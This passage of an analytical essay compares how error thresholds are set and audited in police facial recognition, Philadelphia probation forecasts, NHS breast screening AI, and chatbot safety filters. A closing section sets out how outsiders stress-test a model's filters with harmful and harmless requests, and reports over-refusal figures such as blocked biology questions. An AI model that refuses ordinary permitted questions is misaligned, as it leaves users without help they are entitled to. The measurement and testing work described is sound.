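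The threshold was still 0.60 then. A higher one might not have helped, because some relatives look alike. In NPL's tests on still photographs, a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, which is above any threshold the Met has used. Fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. They accepted that the police may use facial recognition, but argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use it. The court ruled for the Met on 21 April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the court said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination.

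The ruling gives little indication of whether 0.64 is the right threshold. Holgate and Farbey stress that they weren't judging the merits of the technology, and the claimants didn't dispute NPL's methods or argue that the policy was disproportionate. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the judgment an important victory for public safety and the technology "highly accurate". Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026) reports that the claimants' side planned to appeal, and that fixed cameras are planned across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

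Better accuracy wouldn't resolve campaigners' main objection. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects to scanning more than three million people a year in London at all, and says it risks making the city feel like "an open prison". It also disputes that the cameras mainly find serious criminals. A true alert means only that the software identified someone on the watchlist, and the Met's 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests. Liberty, a civil-liberties group, asks in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* for a default ban on live use, with exceptions only for serious need and with independent authorisation.

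### The national database: a threshold raised, then lowered

British police also use facial recognition after a crime, to identify a suspect from an image such as a CCTV still. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says forces run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The software suggests possible matches, and a trained operator compares the faces before passing a match to an investigator.

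The database uses software made by the German company Cognitec, which is different from the software the Met's cameras use. NPL tested the Cognitec software for the Home Office, and in September 2024 police chiefs learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were losing possible matches, and the council reportedly reversed the decision.

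*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Briefly's summary of the investigation, reports that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, 3,500 searches would produce a possible match instead of 14,000. At some settings, the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women.

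The forces' complaint is understandable, but the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many good leads they lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. If most of the lost matches were wrong, the higher threshold saved operators work and protected innocent people, but if most were right, it let many suspects go unidentified. Police could have checked by following up a sample of the matches that only the lower threshold produced.

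The people deciding were also much more likely to notice one error than the other. An investigator whose search returns nothing notices immediately. Someone whose old custody photograph wrongly appears in a list of suspects will probably never find out unless the police question them. With live cameras the reverse is true, because the wrongly identified person may be standing in front of an officer, while the missed suspect has gone.

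The public learned of the bias over a year after police chiefs did. The Home Office acknowledged the bias around the start of December 2025, when it released the National Physical Laboratory (2025) report on the software, and said it had acted on the findings. A week later, Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* and the *Guardian* used internal documents to reveal that forces had argued against the higher threshold.

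The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It calls this disappointing. DIGIT reports that the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Liberty (2025) called it deeply troubling that police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

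The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says police are confident that training and human checks protect the public from the bias. The department nevertheless asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026. It also chose software from another company, Idemia, for a new national search service and had NPL test the software. The Home Office says the results will inform the service's settings.

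The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say what threshold the existing database uses. NPL's test is public, but without the threshold, outsiders can't tell which of its error rates apply to the searches police run every day.

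## Philadelphia's probation forecasts: a preference stated as a number

The Met publishes its threshold but not how much worse it considers one error than the other. Managers at Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department wanted software to forecast which people under their supervision would kill or try to kill someone, and they said that missing one such person was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else. The researchers who built the software published this ratio, the method and the error counts, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the stated preference.

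Philadelphia's probation department supervised about 50,000 people on probation (a sentence served in the community) or on parole from the county jails. In 2006 they made up 22% of the city's murder arrestees and 16% of its murder victims. Officers typically had 150 to 200 cases each and saw most people once a month. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it find the most dangerous people so it could give them closer supervision and more services. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the university, designed the forecasting models.

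### Asking for a ratio

Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, describe "several conversations" with the department's managers about the two errors. The managers thought missing a killer would be very serious. False positives didn't trouble them much, because these mainly meant spending on extra services, which might be a good idea anyway for people likely to commit other serious crimes. When the researchers pushed them for a number, they broadly agreed on a rough ratio of ten to one. The researchers also tried ratios between seven and 12 to one, and the results changed too little for anyone to object.

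By the threshold formula, a ratio of ten to one means flagging anyone whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%.

### Building the ratio into the model

The researchers had about 66,000 past cases and used 30,000 of them to build the model. Within two years, prosecutors had charged 322 of those 30,000 people (1.1%) with homicide or attempted homicide.

The model is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is under 23 or has a conviction involving a gun. At each step, the computer picks the question that best separates the people who were later charged from everyone else. It builds each tree from a different random sample of people and considers only a small random set of facts for each question, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest's forecast is the trees' majority vote.

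A forecast that nobody will kill anyone is right 99% of the time, so a model that treats all errors alike tends to flag almost nobody. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, flagged only two of the 30,000 people and was wrong about one of them. To make the forest flag more people, the researchers gave each tree a sample in which future homicide suspects were more common than in reality. In theory, making a group ten times as common has the same effect as weighting errors about it ten times as heavily. The data had about 92 people without a homicide charge for each person with one, so a ten-to-one cost ratio would require a sample with about nine for each. In practice, the researchers adjusted the mix by trial and error, aiming for about ten false positives per miss.

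### Ten false positives per miss

They then tested the model on the people they had set aside. The table reproduces their counts, with totals added. "Homicide" includes attempted homicide.

| | Forecast: no homicide charge | Forecast: homicide charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not charged | 30,652 | 2,193 | 32,845 |
| Charged | 198 | 147 | 345 |
| Total | 30,850 | 2,340 | 33,190 |

The model produced 2,193 false positives and 198 misses, or 11.1 false positives per miss. On the 30,000 cases used to build the model, each classified only by trees that hadn't been trained on that case, it produced 1,764 false positives and 185 misses, or 9.5 per miss. Berk and colleagues call this very close to the ratio of ten that the managers chose.

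But the managers had given a ratio of costs, and the researchers matched it with a ratio of error counts, which is a different quantity, as it is for Blackstone's ten guilty men. If the department had flagged nobody, it would have missed all 345 people. The model avoided 147 of those misses but added 2,193 false positives, or about 15 for each miss avoided. If a false positive counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, the model's 2,193 false positives and 198 remaining misses total 4,173 units, against 3,450 for flagging nobody. By the managers' ratio, the department would have done better without the forecasts. To prefer the model, they had to consider a miss at least about 15 times as bad as a false positive.

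The people the model flagged were about six times as likely as the average person under supervision to face a homicide charge. A stricter setting that flagged fewer people might have satisfied the ten-to-one ratio. The managers might also have accepted 15 to one if someone had presented that ratio to them.

### From ten to 2.6

Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe the models the department used for every new case from March 2009. The models forecast one of three outcomes over two years. "High risk" meant at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime), "moderate risk" meant only lesser offences, and "low risk" meant none.

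The managers again asked for ten to one. But serious offences followed nearly 10% of new cases, about nine times the rate of homicide charges, and the first model put far more people in the high-risk group than the 15% or so of cases that staff could supervise at that level. After several more attempts, the ratio "turned out to be" about 2.6. The model installed in November 2011 produced 11,700 high-risk false positives and 4,468 misses on the cases used to build it.

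Barnes and Hyatt interpret this as the managers judging a miss to be 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. This interpretation again confuses counts with costs, and they don't report a revised request to compare the result with. The managers settled for a ratio lower than ten because they had too few officers, which had little to do with the harm of either error. The shortage also affected the definition of a serious offence, since including burglary and simple assault would have made the group too large.

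Barnes and Hyatt also tested the department's three live models on the same 15,088 cases from 2001, none of which they had used to build the models.

| High-risk forecasts | Model A (2009) | Model B (2010) | Model C (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| Precision | 22.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| False positives per miss | 1.49 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

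An outsider who can compare several settings on the same cases can estimate how many more false positives the department accepted for each extra offender caught. Compared with Model A, Model C caught about 68 more future serious offenders and wrongly flagged about 374 more people, or 5.5 for each extra offender. Barnes and Hyatt say the department chose the extra caution deliberately, as its managers grew more comfortable with a large high-risk caseload. If so, the department considered a miss at least 5.5 times as bad as a false positive, over twice the published figure. The estimate is rough because the three models used different facts about people, so they differed in more than their thresholds.

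The 2001 cases also show that a model can perform much worse on new data. Model C identified 61% of serious offenders in the data used to build it but only 35% in the 2001 cases. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the two groups may have differed. Another possible reason is that many people had several cases in the construction data, so a tree tested on one of a person's cases may have been built using another.

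### What the tables can't settle

No table can show that ten, or 2.6, was the right ratio. The managers mostly considered how a false positive would burden the department, but the person flagged is burdened too. The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020) describes Darnell Gates, who had to visit a probation office every week after leaving jail in 2018. He called the visits his "leash" and learned only from the reporters that an algorithm had rated him high risk. Gates had a record of violence and may not have been a false positive, but people wrongly flagged face the same demands.

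Both publications say the department's leaders set the ratio, and neither mentions asking probationers, defence lawyers or victims' families. Two of the 2009 paper's five authors worked for the Philadelphia courts, which run the department.

Neither publication breaks down the errors by race. About 65% of the people in the 2009 study were Black. The homicide model's overall false-positive rate was 6.7%, which could be the rate for every group, or could combine 9% for Black people with 2.4% for everyone else. The researchers had the data to work this out, since race was one of the model's inputs. They reported that removing race would increase forecasting error by 2%, and left the city to decide whether to remove it. The three live models didn't use race, but all of them used the person's zip code or facts about it, which can partly indicate race because Philadelphia is highly segregated.

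The ground truth is also imperfect. The researchers counted charges, and fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest, so some "false positives" may have been killers whom the police never caught. The balance of errors also depends on the two-year window. Of the 2001 cases that Model C rated high risk, 21% led to a serious offence within two years and nearly 45% within eight. Barnes and Hyatt therefore argue that many of the false positives were people who offended after the window closed. But the model also missed many more people over eight years. Barnes and Hyatt's figures imply roughly one false positive for every two misses over that period, instead of two false positives for every miss.

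Supervision can also change the outcomes. If closer supervision prevents a robbery, a correct forecast looks like a false positive. Jail has a similar effect, and just under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day. The published tables mostly avoid the supervision problem because they use cases that began before the system went live, but any later check would have to deal with it. The best way to do that is with randomised trials, which the department ran. One found that lighter supervision of low-risk people didn't increase their offending, and another, on high-risk people, was still under way in 2012.

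### Critics and Berk's replies

In 2009 Berk and colleagues wrote that the virtue of a statistical forecast in a democracy is that it is "transparent and debatable". The department later made its forecasts much less open to scrutiny. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How computers are predicting crime* (2017), the department refused to list the factors in its current model or release its annual assessments, though it said it had dropped zip codes. The city's chief public defender didn't know which factors the model used. Berk disagreed with the secrecy and told the newspaper, "There's nothing to hide."

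Lawyers also objected to the factors they knew about. James Funt said that counting earlier stays in the city's jails was unfair to poor people, and Kevin Harden Jr. feared that such tools would become self-fulfilling prophecies. Berk replied that leaving out factors that predict crime, even race and zip code, would lead to more murders, robberies and assaults, and that "we've got to live with trade-offs". Generocity's *That recidivism technology Philadelphia is getting might not account for racist policing* (2016) reports him making a similar point about a planned tool for use after arrest, that removing the bias would make it "lose some accuracy". This is a fair argument if the data record crime equally well for everyone. But if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model can become less accurate at predicting charges without getting worse at predicting crime.

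Some critics object that hardly anyone can follow millions of branching questions. Berk answers that "the human brain is also a black box". That is true, but people can ask a judge for reasons, and a higher court can review them. Berk argues more convincingly that critics should compare the forecasts with those of judges, which he says are less accurate. Neither Berk and colleagues nor Barnes and Hyatt report such a comparison for Philadelphia.

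The most serious criticism concerns what happened to people after the model flagged them. In an affidavit described by the Times, a former probation officer said that when police arrested someone whom the algorithm had rated high risk, the probation office automatically told the jail not to release them. A county spokesman denied this and said that supervisors reviewed every such order. Berk said the algorithm wasn't designed for that use, and that if officials move a model to another decision, "the warranty doesn't apply anymore". The cost ratio can't justify keeping someone in jail either, because the managers chose it when a false positive meant extra appointments and services.

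### After the 2012 report

The department was still using one of Berk's forecasting algorithms when the Times published its article in February 2020. Much of what the public knew about the system in 2017 still came from the 2012 report, according to the Inquirer, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the ratio had changed since.

Barnes and Hyatt advise any agency that builds such a model to have its leaders, not its statisticians, estimate the relative cost of the two errors. It isn't clear how many agencies have done so or published the number. When the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, announced the Philadelphia results, it said the models were "expressly designed to overestimate, rather than underestimate, risk", which gives the direction of the preference but not its size. A 2019 Idaho law requires the methods and data behind bail algorithms to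 be public, and a cost ratio built into a model ought to count as part of its method.

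## Breast cancer screening: a programme that counts both errors

England's breast screening programme sets numerical limits on both false positives and missed cancers, and monitors its services against them. The National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years from about the age of 50 until they turn 71. Two trained readers examine the images, and the service calls the woman back for more tests if the images look suspicious. If the tests find no cancer, the call-back was a false positive. If the readers clear a woman but doctors diagnose breast cancer before her next screening, it counts as an interval cancer, the programme's main measure of missed cancers.

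Doctors call the call-back "recall", and use "sensitivity" for what machine-learning researchers call recall.

### Counting false positives

False positives are easy to count because further tests usually show soon after the call-back whether a woman has cancer. Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that services referred 68,664 women for more tests in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them. The other 52,000 or so were false positives, so precision was 24%.

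According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), services screened 2.15 million women in 2024–25, 10.3% more than in 2023–24, and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women. The increase implies that they screened about 1.95 million women in 2023–24. They therefore called back about 3.5% of the women screened that year, and 2.7% of those screened were called back but did not have cancer.

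### Finding the misses

Missed cancers take much longer to count. The national Screening History Information Management system helps services match new cancer diagnoses to women's screening histories. Services also check whether any of the newly diagnosed women discussed by hospital teams are their former patients.

At least two reviewers then examine the old mammograms independently, without seeing the images from the diagnosis. *Breast screening*, the programme's guidance on interval cancers, says about three in every 1,000 women screened have an interval cancer. In 80% of those cases, no cancer is visible on the old mammogram. Another 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% show a cancer that most readers would have caught.

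The miss rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a miss. The table assumes that screening finds nine cancers per 1,000 women.

| What counts as a miss | Misses per 1,000 women | Share of cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any interval cancer | 3.0 | 25% |
| A cancer visible on the old mammogram, even if subtle | 0.6 | 6% |
| A cancer that most readers would have caught | 0.2 | 2% |

The first definition is the most useful to a woman deciding how much a clear result should reassure her, while the last is better for judging the readers. At these rates, the programme had about nine false positives for every miss in 2023–24 under the first definition and about 130 under the last.

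The last definition also leaves the most room for judgement. A cancer goes into the worst category only if every reviewer agrees it was obvious, and the local service normally organises the review of its own work. The category has legal consequences too. Since November 2014, NHS bodies have had a "duty of candour" to be open with patients when care goes wrong, as *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* describes. The programme's *Interval cancers explained infographic* says that the seven women in every 100 whose cancers most readers would have caught should get a formal apology. The others can ask for the results of their review.

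Interval cancers don't include cancers that readers missed but caught at the next screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammogram-reading AI on past images from 115,973 women at five UK services. The AI caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When the researchers added interval cancers and those found at the next screening, the AI caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%. Some of the added cancers probably weren't visible on the first mammogram, so 54% may be unfairly low, but the 91% figure leaves out every cancer that the original readers missed.

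American rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require less searching. A clinic must follow up the women whose mammograms it judged suspicious. It must also review its old images if it learns that a woman it screened has cancer, but it doesn't have to search a cancer registry for such women.

### Limits on both errors

The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* set an "acceptable" level and a more demanding "achievable" level for most measures. The table shows the acceptable levels, with the achievable levels in brackets.

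| Measure | First screening | Later screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | Under 9% (7%) | Under 4% (3%) |
| Precision of call-backs | At least 8% (12%) | At least 24% (33%) |
| Invasive cancers found, as a multiple of the expected number | At least 1.0 (1.2) | At least 1.0 (1.2) |

The limits for invasive interval cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, are 0.65 per 1,000 women in the first year after screening, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third. The expected number of cancers comes from an old Swedish trial, adjusted for women's ages and raised by 20% because breast cancer has become more common.

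A service could meet the call-back limit by calling back almost nobody, but it would then find too few cancers and have too many interval cancers to meet the other limits. The call-back limit is looser for first screenings because readers have no earlier images for comparison.

According to *Breast screening supporting information*, officials tightened the call-back limit for later screenings from 7% to 4%, based on services' results from 2016 to 2019. The new limits therefore reflect what services were already achieving rather than an explicit judgement of how much worse a miss is than a false positive.

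England's standards also include no minimum call-back rate. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* describes a large study that suggested setting one, because programmes that called back fewer women had more interval cancers. England relies on its detection and interval cancer limits to identify services that call back too few women. That can be slow, because a single service has so few interval cancers that the standards recommend combining at least three years of data.

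Northern Ireland publishes results for each of its four screening units and colours each result green, amber or red. The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026) shows, for example, that the Eastern unit had to repeat 2.2% of women's X-rays during their appointments, above the 2% limit.

*Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* sets out the cancer detection, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) that the NHS expects of individual readers. Readers also take test sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes, through a national scheme called PERFORMS. A test set reveals both kinds of error without years of waiting, but it contains a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does.

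### What call-back rates reveal about preferences

Call-back rates vary widely between countries. The table combines Kelly and colleagues' figures with those from two other sources, all for screening without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the Swedish figures and quote the Spanish ones. The Scottish figures are from de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

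| Place | Women called back | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-west Sweden, 2021–22 | 1.9% | 5.0 | 26% |
| Five UK services, mostly 2016 | 4.0% | 8.0 | 20% |
| Grampian, Scotland, 2023 | 4.5% | 9.7 | 22% |
| Spanish study | 6.2% | 5.7 | 9% |

American readers call back even more women, around one in ten. The Spanish readers called back over three times as many women as the Swedish ones but found only 14% more cancers. This suggests that the Spanish readers were more worried about missing cancers, but the women also differed in age, since the Swedish trial included women from 40 and the Spanish study from 50. British services find more cancers per screening partly because they screen every three years, which gives cancers longer to develop than Sweden's interval of 18 months to two years.

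Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Of the five UK services that Kelly and colleagues studied, one called back 4.9% of women and another 3.2%. The first found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the second 8.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

Calling back more women brings diminishing returns because readers start with the most suspicious images. De Vries and colleagues' study in Grampian shows this with two settings of an AI called Mia. At the looser setting, Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had cleared. Senior readers reviewed their images and called back 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The stricter setting would have flagged 896 women, leading to 45 call-backs and 10 cancers. That is 3.5 false positives per cancer found, whereas the looser setting adds nine false positives to find one more cancer. A service that chose the looser setting knowing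 this would be treating a missed cancer as at least nine times as bad as an unnecessary call-back (ignoring the readers' extra work).

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The best evidence on how AI changes both errors comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening by two readers or screening supported by an AI called Transpara.

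Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to view the marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to call back women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of that group.

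*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up to Hernström and colleagues' earlier results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
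| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives, and it took 44% fewer readings. A lower threshold alone would probably have added many more false positives, so AI and radiologists together were probably a better detector than two radiologists.

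The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI didn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded.

### Overdiagnosis

If AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screenings, the 76 extra detections should have meant about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. In total, about 420 cancers were detected at screening or between screenings with AI, and 355 without. If AI made no difference to the total, a gap of 65 or more would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

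Ordinary screening might have found some of the extra cancers at the next round, which the follow-up didn't cover. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms or threatened the woman's life, but she may still have surgery and other treatment for them. Neither error count includes this harm, because a biopsy confirms the cancer and the programme records a correct detection.

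Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity. If all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 77%, and AI's advantage would shrink from almost seven percentage points to three.

The trial's researchers think most of the extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and screening with AI found no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most often associated with overdiagnosis, than screening without it. It also found 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with six without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, also says the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

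But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly, so the panel's conclusion seems premature. Results from the next screening round would help to test it. If the AI group then has about 65 fewer cancers than the other group, AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, but if the gap persists, overdiagnosis becomes more likely.

England has stated a preference on part of this question. Its screening standards acknowledge that experts disagree about whether finding non-invasive cancers prevents deaths or leads to unnecessary surgery. Until there is definitive evidence, the standards advise services to find as many of these cancers as possible, especially high-grade ones. They set a minimum detection rate but no maximum.

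### Who sets the AI's threshold

In the Swedish trial, ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, calibrated the scores so that each would cover about a tenth of women. The trial's rules determined what happened at each score. The calibration didn't fit the local population perfectly, since only 7.2% of women scored 10. Radiologists made the final decision, so poor calibration could send the wrong cases to a second reader but couldn't trigger a recall by itself.

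Mia's maker, Kheiron, offers six preset thresholds, which are checked against local data before use. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the AI before the Grampian study, but de Vries and colleagues lacked the time and approvals, so they used thresholds based on older local data. They also paused updates to the X-ray machines. In earlier work in Grampian, a software upgrade to those machines had roughly tripled the share of women Mia flagged, although neither the AI nor its threshold had changed. Human readers' call-back rates stayed much the same.

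*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a partial remedy. Using a separate threshold for each of three types of machine cut the number of mammograms that an AI flagged by almost a third.

Kelly and colleagues used historical data to choose a threshold for each service that favoured sensitivity over specificity. They then ran Google's AI in the background at two London services, without affecting patients' care. The AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers made the thresholds stricter, aiming to bring the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. One service met that target, with 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the first reader. At the other, the AI's rate was still 10%, against 4.7% for the first reader.

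The researchers adjusted the thresholds using call-back rates because they couldn't yet know which women would develop interval cancers. Call-back rates can quickly show that an AI is calling back too many women, but not how many cancers a stricter threshold will miss. Kelly and colleagues also say the AI's scores aren't perfectly calibrated as probabilities of cancer, so you couldn't work out an exact cost ratio even from a published threshold.

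According to the University of Glasgow, the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for NHS breast screening because the evidence is too limited and not good enough. The trade article *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* says a British trial called EDITH will compare AI tools at 30 sites.

### What the counting depends on

Counting misses this way requires a record of what later happened to the people the system cleared. Sweden's trial used a regional cancer registry, and England has its national matching system. Kelly and colleagues found that local records could be incomplete, and added known interval cancers to their sample until each service matched its national rate. Germany tracks misses too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme detected about 70–72% of cancers between 2011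 and 2016. Chatbot developers have no comparable record of what users did with the answers they received. Sampling what got through, as Meta does to measure prevalence, can also estimate misses, but only if reviewers can recognise a violation.

Common definitions matter just as much. England's standards specify which women to count, what to divide by and how long to wait, while the EU lets each platform choose the sample behind its recall figure. Even good definitions differ between countries. England's rate of three interval cancers per 1,000 women covers three years, and Sweden's rate of 1.76 covers two.

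Inspectors from outside the local service also check its work. NHS England's public *Screening Quality Assurance visit report* on Nottingham, for example, gives the findings of a visit in May 2025. These inspectors are part of the NHS, so they are less independent than an outside auditor. In Scotland, researchers can apply for access to anonymised records and mammograms, and decisions typically take six to eight weeks. De Vries and colleagues analysed their data in a secure workspace that Kheiron couldn't enter.

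The last requirement is time. The Swedish trial screened its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Anthropic released three versions of Fable 5 in five months and also changed the filters between releases, so a three-year count of misses would describe safeguards it had long since replaced.

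## How outsiders can test a threshold

Chatbot filters have no equivalent of the NHS's cancer records, so the simplest way for outsiders to find errors is to send a filter cases whose right outcome they already know and count the ones it gets wrong.

### Sending test cases

If a filter misses a share $m$ of harmful requests, the chance that it catches $n$ of them in a row is $(1-m)^n$. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 requests, that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A tester who sends 300 harmful requests and finds no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. When there are no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of requests.

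| Harmful cases sent | Misses found | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 attack runs, a measured miss rate of 0.7%. By this method, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

The same arithmetic works for false positives. In the June 2026 exam-question test, Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 45%. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so the true rate for that subject was probably at least 82%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* calls mathematics, philosophy and econometrics "clean" because the filters blocked none of their 45 questions, but a filter that blocks 6% of such questions could also block none of 45. The filters blocked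 none of the 15 computer security questions either, so the true rate there could be as high as 18%. These ranges account for chance but not for how the tester picked the questions.

Outsiders can also find out what a filter reacts to. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, tested it with ordinary people's questions about their health. Fallback was most common for questions with words such as "survive" (95%) and "cancer" (90%). The researchers concluded that it followed disease vocabulary and the question's framing, not unsafe intent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 questions that triggered fallback, which suggests that another developer considered most of them harmless.

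Anyone with an account can run tests like these, but sending harmful requests usually breaks the operator's terms of use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals for a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith testers from legal retaliation and account suspension. Without one, testers need the operator's permission. They also need the expertise to write realistic harmful requests and somewhere secure to keep any answers. In practice, independent testers mostly measure false positives. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology filter blocks, so even harmless tests in that subject can cost money.

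### Working backwards from hit rates

Test cases measure errors at the current setting, but they don't reveal the threshold. Researchers who study discrimination have tried to infer hidden thresholds from the results of past decisions, such as how often police searches find drugs or weapons. The obvious method is to compare hit rates, the share of searches that succeed (also called precision). If searches of one group succeed less often, police seem to be searching that group on weaker suspicion.

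Comparing hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband, can wrongly suggest that police apply different thresholds to different groups. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example. Some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1% chance. Some Black drivers have a 50% chance and the rest have a 1% chance. Police search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so both groups face the same threshold, but searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the threshold is the minimum chance that leads to a search, while the hit rate is an average over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold.

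Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, uses the search rate as well as the hit rate. In a simplified example, a platform removes 25% of the posts it checks, and 70% of the removals are correct. If the posts' probabilities of breaking the rules are spread evenly between zero and some maximum $M$, and the platform removes the top quarter, its threshold is $0.75M$. The average probability among removed posts is halfway between $0.75M$ and $M$, or $0.875M$. Setting that equal to 70% gives a maximum of 80% and a threshold of 60%, so the platform would be treating a wrongful removal as 1.5 times as bad as a miss.

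The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread of probabilities. If a quarter of the posts each had a 70% chance of breaking the rules and the rest had a 10% chance, the platform would report the same figures. Its threshold could then be anywhere between 10% and 70%, so it might consider a miss almost nine times as bad as a wrongful removal.

The real test assumes a more flexible curve, whose average and spread are both unknown. With the threshold, that makes three unknowns for each racial group in each police department, but only two observed rates. For four groups in 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each curve combines a group effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every group.

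"The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination" applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. The inferred search thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. By the threshold formula, police accepted about six fruitless searches of white drivers to find one with contraband, but about 13 fruitless searches of Black drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which on its own would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test pointed to bias against Black drivers instead, with inferred thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers.

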